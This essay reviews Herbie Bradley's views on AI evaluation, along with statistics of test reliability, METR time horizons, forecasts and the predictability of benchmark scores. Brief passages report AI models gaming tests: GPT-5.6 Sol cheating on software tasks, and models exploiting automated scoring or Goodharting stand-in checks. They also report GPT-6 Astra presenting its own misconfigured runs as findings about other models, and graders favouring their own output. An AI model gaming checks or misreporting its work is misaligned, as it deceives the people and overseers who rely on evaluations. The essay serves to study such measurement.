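# Herbie Bradley on the science of AI evaluation

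## Who Herbie Bradley is and what he has said about evaluation

Herbie Bradley is a machine-learning and AI policy researcher who helped set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Bradley worked there and at its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, from summer 2023 until October 2024, and his work included research on evaluations. An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what an AI model can do or tends to do.

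Developers need evaluations to find out what a model has learned from the very large amounts of data they train it on, because they do not program its abilities by hand. Governments also want evaluations so that they don't have to take a company's word that a new model is safe. Researchers disagree about whether the tests are good enough for these purposes, and several groups have called for a "science" of evaluation to improve them. Bradley has said less about this in public than his career might suggest. He has written one essay of his own and a paper with eight others, given a conference talk and an interview, and made a few remarks in a think tank's article.

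### Career

Bradley came to evaluation from building language models. In 2022 and 2023 he was a researcher at EleutherAI, a group that develops language models in the open, and at a related lab, CarperAI. He says on his personal site that he supervised the CarperAI volunteers who built OpenELM, software that combines language models with evolutionary algorithms to generate varied training data. An evolutionary algorithm produces many candidates, scores them and builds the next round from the best, so its designer, like an evaluator, has to decide what the score should measure.

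He also co-wrote the 2023 paper on Pythia. Happenstance, a site with machine-made professional profiles, describes Pythia as a suite of 16 language models with many saved checkpoints, released so that researchers could study how models change with training and size. Bradley's doctoral research, in Cambridge's Department of Engineering, is about improving the diversity and quality of the data that language models generate. A biography at Cambridge's Bennett School also lists interests in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new things without a fixed goal.

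The UK government set up AISI in November 2023, the month of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's staff describe its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, four months after Bradley left, and kept its initials. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot force a company to hand over a model and relies on the labs' goodwill.

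Bradley says that in government he helped to build the team, advised on policy, helped to organise the Bletchley summit and did research on evaluations for frontier AI. He does not name any particular evaluation. While he was there, the UK AI Security Institute published its first technical post on its tests and released Inspect, its software for running them, as open source. It announced both in *Our fourth progress report*. Bradley's site does not list either as his own work.

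After leaving, he started a blog, AI Pathways, to make the future of AI "more publicly legible", as he puts it in *About AI Pathways*. He also advised governments, think tanks and startups. In August 2025, with the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, he published *The Great Refactor*, a proposal to rewrite critical software libraries in programming languages that rule out a common class of security flaw. The latest news of him is from summer 2026, when Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), described him as a Cambridge PhD candidate founding an AI startup in San Francisco. She does not name the company.

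### The public record

The essay *Glimpses of AI Progress* is the only long statement Bradley wrote alone. Happenstance dates it to March 2025, which fits the text, since Bradley treats the model GPT-4.5 as new and a footnote refers to "soon-to-be-released" research by METR, a Berkeley institute that tests how far AI systems can act on their own. He wrote for people who work in AI policy. Most of the essay is about the speed of progress, the cost of running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without close supervision) and the coming shortage of computing power. He discusses evaluation as part of his explanation of progress, under the slogan "the model does the eval", which means that once researchers can build a test for an ability, models get good at it.

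Bradley offers these claims as heuristics. He ran no experiments for the essay, and he based his estimates of what agents can do on dozens of conversations with lab researchers and on METR's forthcoming work. The essay is therefore only weak evidence that his claims are right, though it is good evidence of what he thought five months after leaving AISI. The second part he promised, on the economy and geopolitics, does not seem to have appeared. The only available account of his earlier essay, "AI Strategy for a New American President" (January 2025), is a one-sentence summary by Happenstance, which mentions export controls and a turn towards defence in US policy but not evaluation.

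In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) asked why test scores are so much harder to forecast than other results of making a model bigger. They traced much of the difficulty to the wrong answer choices in multiple-choice tests. Pythia was one of the five model families in their data. Bradley is the seventh of nine authors and is listed under Cambridge, although he worked at AISI for most of that year. We can infer from his authorship that he stood behind the result, but not which ideas were his or that the paper states AISI's position.

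The International Conference on Machine Learning's page for Bradley (2024), *UK AI Safety Institute: Overview & Agents Evals*, gives his name, the title and the workshop, which was on trustworthy AI models and agents, but no abstract. We therefore know that he presented AISI's testing of agents to other researchers in 2024, but not what he argued. His colleague Cozmin Ududec spoke at another workshop of the same conference. In the public abstract for *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute*, Ududec (2024) described evaluations of dangerous capabilities, societal impacts, safeguards and agents, and said that the team was beginning to study how to predict specific capabilities. Prediction is also the subject of the paper Bradley had co-signed, but Ududec was speaking for the institute, so his abstract is evidence only of its programme, not of what Bradley argued in his talk.

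After Bradley left government, Bektimirova interviewed him in *The Codemakers* for The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank. The network's two-sentence summary mentions Britain's AI advantage and what AISI can teach about state capacity (a government's ability to get things done), but not measurement. His 2026 remarks to CEPA are also about institutions, specifically why AISI succeeded and whether one evaluator could set standards for the world.

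### Reliability, validity and elicitation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. She gives it twenty programs, each with one flaw she knows about, and counts the flaws it finds. The model's success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

The model finds twelve flaws on Monday and eight on Tuesday, with the same programs and instructions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. Measurement reliability is how far a test gives the same result when repeated, and here it is poor. If the model has an even chance of finding the flaw in each of the twenty programs, and the attempts are independent, the number it finds has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2. The gap between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a gap of four is not unusual,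 and the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the model had got worse. More runs would give her a steadier average, but she needs four times as many to halve the random error. To learn how the model would do on other programs, she needs to test it on more of them, because repeating the same twenty tells her little about that.

Bradley uses "reliability" to mean success rate, rather than consistency of measurement, when he writes in *Glimpses of AI Progress* that AI systems average "80% reliability" on ten-minute tasks. A model that finds the same two flaws out of twenty in every run, for example, has a success rate of 10 per cent, even though the measurement is perfectly consistent.

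Now suppose the evaluator took her twenty flaws from a public database, and the model's training data included the published reports. The model may recognise a famous bug without being able to analyse the code. It could consistently score eighteen out of twenty, and the score would still be a bad guide to how well it can analyse a program nobody has examined before. The problem is the test's validity, which is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The evaluator can fix this by planting new flaws or by using flaws discovered only after the model's training ended. Because validity always depends on the conclusion, the original test is still a fair measure of how well the model remembers known bugs.

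Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. In the first version of the test, the model could only read the code, while a human expert would run the program, feed it strange inputs and watch where it crashed. With the same tools and a few hours, the model might score fourteen instead of three, without any change to the model itself.

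This is the most awkward of the problems for a government worried about dangerous abilities, because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A confirmed new flaw shows that the model can find flaws. If the model finds none, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough and an attacker with better tools and more patience would have done better.

### Calls for a science of evaluation

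Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in 2024 for a "science of evals". Its researchers complained that small changes in the format of a question could change a score substantially, and that each new prompting technique might overturn earlier findings about what models could not do. They compared the field to aviation in its first decades. They wanted agreed methods, statistical estimates of confidence and, in time, formal standards firm enough for laws to refer to. They were judging the models and tests of the time, and their point about sensitivity to the wording of prompts is the most likely to be out of date.

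The demand had broadened a year later. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They ask for consistent measuring instruments whose results generalise beyond the test, and take three lessons from fields such as medicine and car safety.

Their first lesson is that metrics must track performance in the real world, which means monitoring systems after release as well as testing them before. Drug regulators do this, and reports of side effects led to adjusted dosage advice on COVID-19 vaccines for teenage boys. A survey that Weidinger and colleagues cite found that, by the end of 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. A second lesson is that researchers must keep refining what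 they measure. Monitoring might reveal that AI-written code works but that users often misunderstand it, and evaluators could then start testing whether the code is easy to read. The flaw-finding test also doesn't measure whether programmers understand the reports, and a correct report is of little use to a programmer who misreads it. Weidinger and colleagues also want lasting institutions and money for evaluation. In 2022, running HELM, a broad set of language-model tests from Stanford, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

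By October 2025, AISI had adopted the phrase for its Science of Evaluation team, which published *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Bradley had left AISI a year earlier, and nothing connects him with the team. In September 2026, Osborne and Barez's *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026) still called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

Bradley has made some of the same points, though usually for other purposes. He writes in *Glimpses of AI Progress* that a model's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on a closely related one, and that minor differences in a prompt can change results drastically. Apollo made a similar complaint and concluded that evaluators need better methods, whereas Bradley concludes that developers should let models find their own way of reasoning instead of imposing a human one. He also warns researchers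 not to over-optimise models for stand-in measures of success, because real-world performance may suffer. Weidinger and colleagues have a similar worry about benchmarks, but Bradley's warning is for people who train models. Like Weidinger and colleagues, he would rather describe abilities in specific, broad domains than give one figure for general ability.

Bradley suggests that AI labs give a body such as the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy statistics on how fast automated research is moving, because the labs otherwise guard that information closely. This is his clearest request for a new measurement, and Weidinger and colleagues do not make it. He has gone a step further towards a science of evaluation as a co-author of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who hope that others will extend their work to evaluations whose results researchers can predict as models grow.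 Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford co-wrote both that paper and the one by Weidinger and colleagues, and the two have overlapping aims.

Bradley does not call for error bars on test results, common rules for elicitation, formal testing standards or monitoring after release in any of his available statements. He may well favour all of them, as most people who have worked on evaluations would. He comes closest to Weidinger and colleagues on institutions. He told CEPA that funding and freedom to operate were among the reasons for AISI's success, which fits their case for investment. They also praise the US Food and Drug Administration for bringing drug and food testing together in a single agency. Bradley, by CEPA's account, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for AI worldwide.

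## What a capability score measures

Bradley uses the slogan "the model does the eval" to argue that AI improves faster at abilities researchers can measure robustly. Researchers can turn such an ability into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and developers then train models on similar tasks until the scores rise. Bradley concludes that AI will eventually do well at almost anything people can specify and quantify, but badly at what they struggle to define, such as writing fiction as good as the best 0.1 per cent.

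The training step uses reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's successful attempts to make similar ones more likely. This is easy where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. In *Glimpses of AI Progress*, Bradley argues that developers can also use "pseudo-verifiers", approximate checks built from specialised models, rules of thumb and format requirements. He thinks these could work for legal writing, for example. He also expects some skills to transfer to other tasks without direct training. DeepSeek's r1 backtracks and reconsiders when it writes a story, much as it does on a mathematics problem, although he sees no sign that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach it storytelling.

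This argument depends heavily on the word "robustly". The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A model can also learn to satisfy an approximate check without doing the job. If a developer rewards draft contracts for containing every required clause, the model may learn to write contracts that include them all but contradict themselves. Bradley warns against this danger in saying not to "Goodhart" stand-in measures. The term refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Models also exploit tests that a program scores. METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to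 the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 newsletter, *AISN #76*.

To tell real improvement from over-optimisation, an evaluator can give the model new tasks and grade them differently. A real gain should mostly remain. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, performance dropped substantially.

### Uneven skills and uncertain scores

Bradley wrote that success on one task is a poor guide to success on a similar one. His example was GPT-4o, which still lost to nominally weaker competitors on many types of problem. He expected performance to become less uneven as models improved. After early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. But the gaps no longer come from simple errors, which makes them harder to describe and presumably harder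 to test for.

Unevenness is a problem for validity. A test contains only a sample of the tasks in a domain, so its score is a good guide to the domain only if models that succeed on the sample tend to succeed on the rest. Sensitivity to prompts makes measurement less reliable, since two evaluators who word the same question differently may get different results. The choice of tools can matter even more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a powerful set of tools and 63 per cent with the standard set. Either score is incomplete without a description of the set-up.

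Chance affects scores even when the prompts and tools stay the same. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 65. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100), or about 6.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 13 points. B's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from minus 8 to plus 18 points, so the evaluator can't say which model is better. She would need about 720 questions per model to reduce the margin to 5 points.

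She can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package called evalstats, recommends this because it cancels noise that the models share. If B alone gets ten questions right, A alone gets five, and they agree on the other 85, the margin of error falls to about 7.5 points, which is still too wide to separate two models 5 points apart.

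Repeated attempts at the same task can make a test look more precise than it is. METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A fifth attempt therefore adds little information. If each model's 100 results came from five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the margin would be about 26 points instead of 13. This assumes the same pattern of results and a separate set of tasks for each model.

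HiBayES is AISI's method for data of this kind. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, published it seven months after Bradley left, and he is not an author. The method treats each attempt as a success or failure with some probability p, and builds up the log-odds of success from several parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + effect of the model + effect of the domain + effect of the task + effect of the prompt

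This is a simplified version, and an evaluator can add or drop terms. The software estimates all the effects together, accounting for which attempts belong to which task and which tasks belong to which domain. It also uses "partial pooling", so results in one group inform the estimates for similar groups. For example, if a model passes all three of its cryptography tasks, a simple average gives it 100 per cent. Partial pooling moves that estimate towards the model's results on other security tasks, and does so more when there are fewer attempts. Luettgau and colleagues designed the method to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

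HiBayES gives a range of plausible success rates with a probability for each, which matters when a developer or government has set a danger threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold of 25 per cent and ask whether 24.9 per cent is harmless and 25.1 per cent risky. Their point applies more strongly to small tests. If a model solves 4 tasks out of 20, its score of 20 per cent is below the threshold, but an evaluator who started by treating every success rate as equally likely would still find a 37 per cent chance that the true rate is above 25 per cent.

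*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods which ignore this grouping give biased estimates and can produce false differences between models. HiBayES takes more work because analysts must choose starting assumptions and check that the calculation has converged. It can measure the prompt effects Bradley describes only if evaluators have tried several prompts, and no statistical method can correct for a test that uses the wrong tasks.

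### Time horizons by domain

Bradley prefers to describe an agent by the length of task it can handle. He starts from a framework called t-AGI, in which AI can first stand in for a remote worker on tasks that take an expert 30 minutes, then on two-hour tasks, and so on. He adds that researchers should hold the success rate fixed when they plot progress. He drops the "G", for "general", because a model that can code a two-hour feature may fail at something a junior consultant does in ten minutes. His "t-AI" is a time horizon for a broad domain, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate.

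Bradley is inconsistent about this, because earlier in the essay he defines the time horizon as how long agents "can act autonomously and reliably", which is a different quantity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects that reading, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent takes 20 minutes to do a job that takes an engineer two hours, the job counts as a two-hour task.

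Later results support Bradley's point about domains. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. A company that used the general index to choose a model for writing code would pick the wrong one.

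METR introduced its version of the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of h, METR (2026) calculates the horizon at any success rate p as

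h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80 per cent, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted them, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a β of about 0.8. The choice of success rate changes the answer more than fivefold, so Bradley is right that a horizon means little without one.

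Time horizons are easier to interpret than benchmark scores, but both have units that vary in size. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This fits the broader complaint of Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size.

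### Bradley's forecasts

Bradley's forecasts started from his March 2025 statement that AI systems succeeded at ten-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. He put the time horizon, meaning the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, at 30 minutes or more in areas such as software engineering, and longer still at a 50 per cent success rate. He expected "these time horizons" to reach about 8 to 12 hours by mid-2026 and a full day by 2027. He did not specify a success rate or domain for the forecast, so it could be right for one success rate or domain and wrong for another.

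He was right for a 50 per cent success rate on METR's software-heavy tasks, and if anything slightly too cautious. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.7 to 10.4. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

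The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In early 2026 METR (2026) called its test suite nearly saturated, meaning that leading models scored too high for METR to tell them apart. The suite had 31 tasks of more than eight hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five. In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The growth rate is more reliable, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis.

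METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities relevant to R&D as also "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He gives no success rate, but if he is using METR's usual 50 per cent, models passed Bradley's "full day" before 2027.

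The forecast probably failed at an 80 per cent success rate, the rate Bradley had just used for his ten-minute figure. If later models have curves as steep as GPT-5's, an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of about 44 hours. Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon was 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would reach only about 26 hours by June, or a little under five hours at 80 per cent. This calculation is rough, and METR's suite could not have reliably measured a 44-hour horizon at the time.

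The forecast looks much worse outside METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at 80 per cent success, and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Both estimates are close to the ten minutes Bradley had given for the average task in early 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the 26.7 hours is Naam's projection and not a METR measurement, some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and he had little data from Anthropic. But METR itself says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that its human times come from people with little knowledge of the project.

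Bradley also expected the leading labs to build prototypes of a fully automated AI researcher before 2026. In September 2026, Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI saw GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. That suggests Bradley's prediction was too early, although "prototype" is vague enough to make this debatable.

### Mathematics and office work

People can use the slogan "the model does the eval" to explain almost any result after the fact, by saying that the ability was measurable if models do well and wasn't properly defined if they do badly. The slogan is only useful as a prediction if someone says beforehand which abilities are easy to grade. Bradley's emphasis on easy checking suggests a reasonable rule, that abilities a program can check should improve first.

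FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, fits that rule well because a program can check the answers. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and the tier is now saturated. The score alone can't show whether the model became better at mathematics or only at this kind of problem. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has also helped to solve long-standing open problems. Because it cannot have memorised those answers, much of the gain must be real.

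Epoch's study of its own work tests the other half of the prediction. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent of the required items. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, like coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for its test models too low, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

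*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index. Eleven tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely (evalstats does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items), but a benchmark index that does not show a difference this large is a poor guide to how well models do office work.

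These results fit Bradley's prediction, with a qualification. Epoch defined good work in enough detail to mark it item by item, and the models still fell short. A definition is not enough for fast progress if an expert has to read every attempt. Epoch also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Bradley would expect this as developers extend training to more kinds of work.

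Some evidence goes against Bradley. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for something impressive to show his readers, gave it almost no other instructions, and saw creativity, judgement and playfulness in the video it made. This is one writer's opinion of one video, but nobody has a good benchmark for playfulness, so Bradley's rule would predict little of it. Bradley's own point about skills spreading from mathematics to stories may explain the video better.

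### AI as test designer and grader

Bradley expects more capable models to make evaluations easier to build. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is evidence that models cannot yet design useful evaluations alone, but Bradley's claim does not require that they can. A researcher who knows what she wants to measure may well build a test faster if a model writes the code and tries out the questions.

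He is also optimistic about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Models reason better when they have more computing time, so he suggests that developers could solve the problem by giving the evaluating model more of it. This is plausible when the evaluator can use the extra time to check something, for instance by running a program on thousands of inputs.

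Extra computing time is less obviously useful when the grader is biased. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a grader always adds five points to its own work, the average of a thousand grades will be precise but still five points too high. Hong's result does not show whether longer reasoning would reduce the bias or only produce better arguments for the same verdict. A developer who used such grades as rewards would also be training the next model to share the grader's preferences. Bradley sees part of this problem and warns in the same essay that a language model used as the only check, without any grounding, "will usually fail to scale".

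AI does better at routine grading. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that AI graders were about as accurate as non-expert people and more cost-efficient, and recommended using AI to replace or assist such people in large evaluations. This is compatible with Epoch's result, since Epoch compared models with its own experienced staff. METR's models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for which even experts have no answer key.

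The practical response is to measure the graders as well. UK AISI assesses an AI grader's quality while it grades, using the same family of statistical models as HiBayES. Evalstats can use a small set of human grades to correct a much larger set of AI grades, but it requires at least 15 human grades.

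## Why benchmark scores are hard to predict from a model's scale

Bradley's forecasts extended a trend over time, but a developer planning a new model would rather predict its abilities from its size and the amount of training data, which she knows before paying for the training. This works well for the training loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text, but much less well for the benchmark scores that governments and customers care about. Schaeffer and colleagues, including Bradley, tried to explain the difference in a paper first posted in 2024 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

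### Training compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. For a language model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and D tokens of training text (words or pieces of words), it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²³ FLOP.

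In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a log likelihood of −0.69, and a probability of 0.02 gives −3.91. The loss is the average log likelihood with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the same measure on another scale.

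Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss that training can still remove. Some loss always remains because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers have no agreed theory of why the curve has this shape, but two properties of the loss help make it smooth. It averages over a huge number of tokens, so luck with any one of them hardly matters, and it gives credit for partial progress. Raising the right token's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the loss, even though the probability is still low. A developer can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model.

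### From log likelihood to accuracy

In the multiple-choice tests that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, the model does not write an answer. The evaluator looks up the probability it gives to each listed answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. She starts from L, the negative log likelihood of the right answer, and calculates:

p(right) = exp(−L)

share(right) = p(right) / (sum of p over all the listed answers)

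accuracy = 1 if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise

The second formula is needed because the model spreads its probability over everything it could write, and most of that is not on the list.

Suppose a question has four answer choices. A small model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right answer, 0.01 to one wrong answer, and almost zero to the other two. A larger model assigns 0.04 to the right answer and 0.05 to the same wrong answer.

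| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood of the right answer | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Share among the listed answers | 67% | 44% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, but it still gets the question wrong because it gives a wrong answer a higher probability. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's log likelihood would not be enough to predict accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

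### What the experiment found

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to see how often this matters. Each family consisted of either models of different sizes or snapshots from one model's training, so compute varied within it. For every question, they calculated the correlation between compute and the score, where 1 means the two rise together perfectly. They then looked at how many questions had a high correlation at each stage of the calculation.

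Their main example is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log likelihood as the score, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting log likelihood to probability did not change the rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. With the right answer's share as the score, only about 40 per cent of questions passed 0.75, and the figure for accuracy was lower still. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The full ordering from log likelihood down to accuracy held in at least 82 to 90 per cent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

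The drop from 90 to 40 per cent is good evidence for the explanation, because the only new information at that stage is the probability of the wrong answers. Testing more questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the errors may not cancel out. If probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the model's choice may change or stay the same, depending on how close each was to the right answer in probability.

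A natural remedy is a score without a sharp cut-off between right and wrong. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each answer's share and its ideal value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others:

Brier score = (1 − share(right))² + sum of share(wrong)² over the wrong answers

A lower Brier score is better. Earlier research had found that some apparently sudden leaps in ability disappear with smooth scores like this one. But the Brier score is calculated from the shares, so the wrong answers already affect it. In the example above, it gets worse, from 0.22 to 0.62, while the log likelihood improves. On the real benchmarks, converting the shares to Brier scores left the correlations with compute almost unchanged. The Brier score tracked compute better than accuracy did, but it didn't restore the correlation lost in calculating the shares.

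Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question. They found some support for this approach, since the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute grows. However, for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They did not test whether anyone could make such forecasts. They already had the results for all the model sizes, whereas a forecaster would have to predict at what scale the answers will switch between right and wrong.

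The paper's models were also small. The largest training run took about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ that some regulators use as a threshold, and the models had at most 13 billion parameters. They were base models, which have had pretraining but not the later training that turns models into assistants or agents. An agent fixing a bug has no list of answers to choose from, so the paper's explanation does not directly apply.

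Agents may have a similar problem for a different reason. If an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 98 to 99 per cent raises its success rate on the task from 36 to 61 per cent. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent can't correct its mistakes. A small error in forecasting the success rate on each step would therefore cause a large error in the forecast for the whole task.

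### Later attempts to forecast scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, confirmed that the difficulty is common. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. Results also varied with the experimental set-up. Scores on the CommonsenseQA benchmark followed a clean curve in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's. The second group used fewer answer choices, a kind of change that Schaeffer and colleagues would expect to matter, but the groups also differed in model design and question format, so the number of choices may not be the cause.

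The best evidence on the other side is from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute C:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Krajewski and colleagues fitted A and α separately for each benchmark and corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing. If, for example, each tenfold increase in compute halves −log(Q), accuracy rises from 6 per cent to 25, 50, 71 and then 84 per cent, so the gains first grow and then shrink. When they fitted the curve to smaller models and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, and by 0.7 points on ARC Challenge.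 Predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave errors about three times as large, because the errors from the two steps compounded.

This seriously challenges the idea that accuracy is unpredictable, but it is less of a challenge to the explanation of why results on single questions are unpredictable, because Krajewski and colleagues predicted the average over a whole benchmark, while Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations question by question. The errors on single questions evidently cancel out better than the earlier paper suggested, at least when one team trains all the models in the same way. When Krajewski and colleagues switched to training data with little code or mathematics, scores in those subjects fell to about chance. Their forecasts also became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. An extrapolation of 6.7 times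 is also short for anyone worried about the next generation of models.

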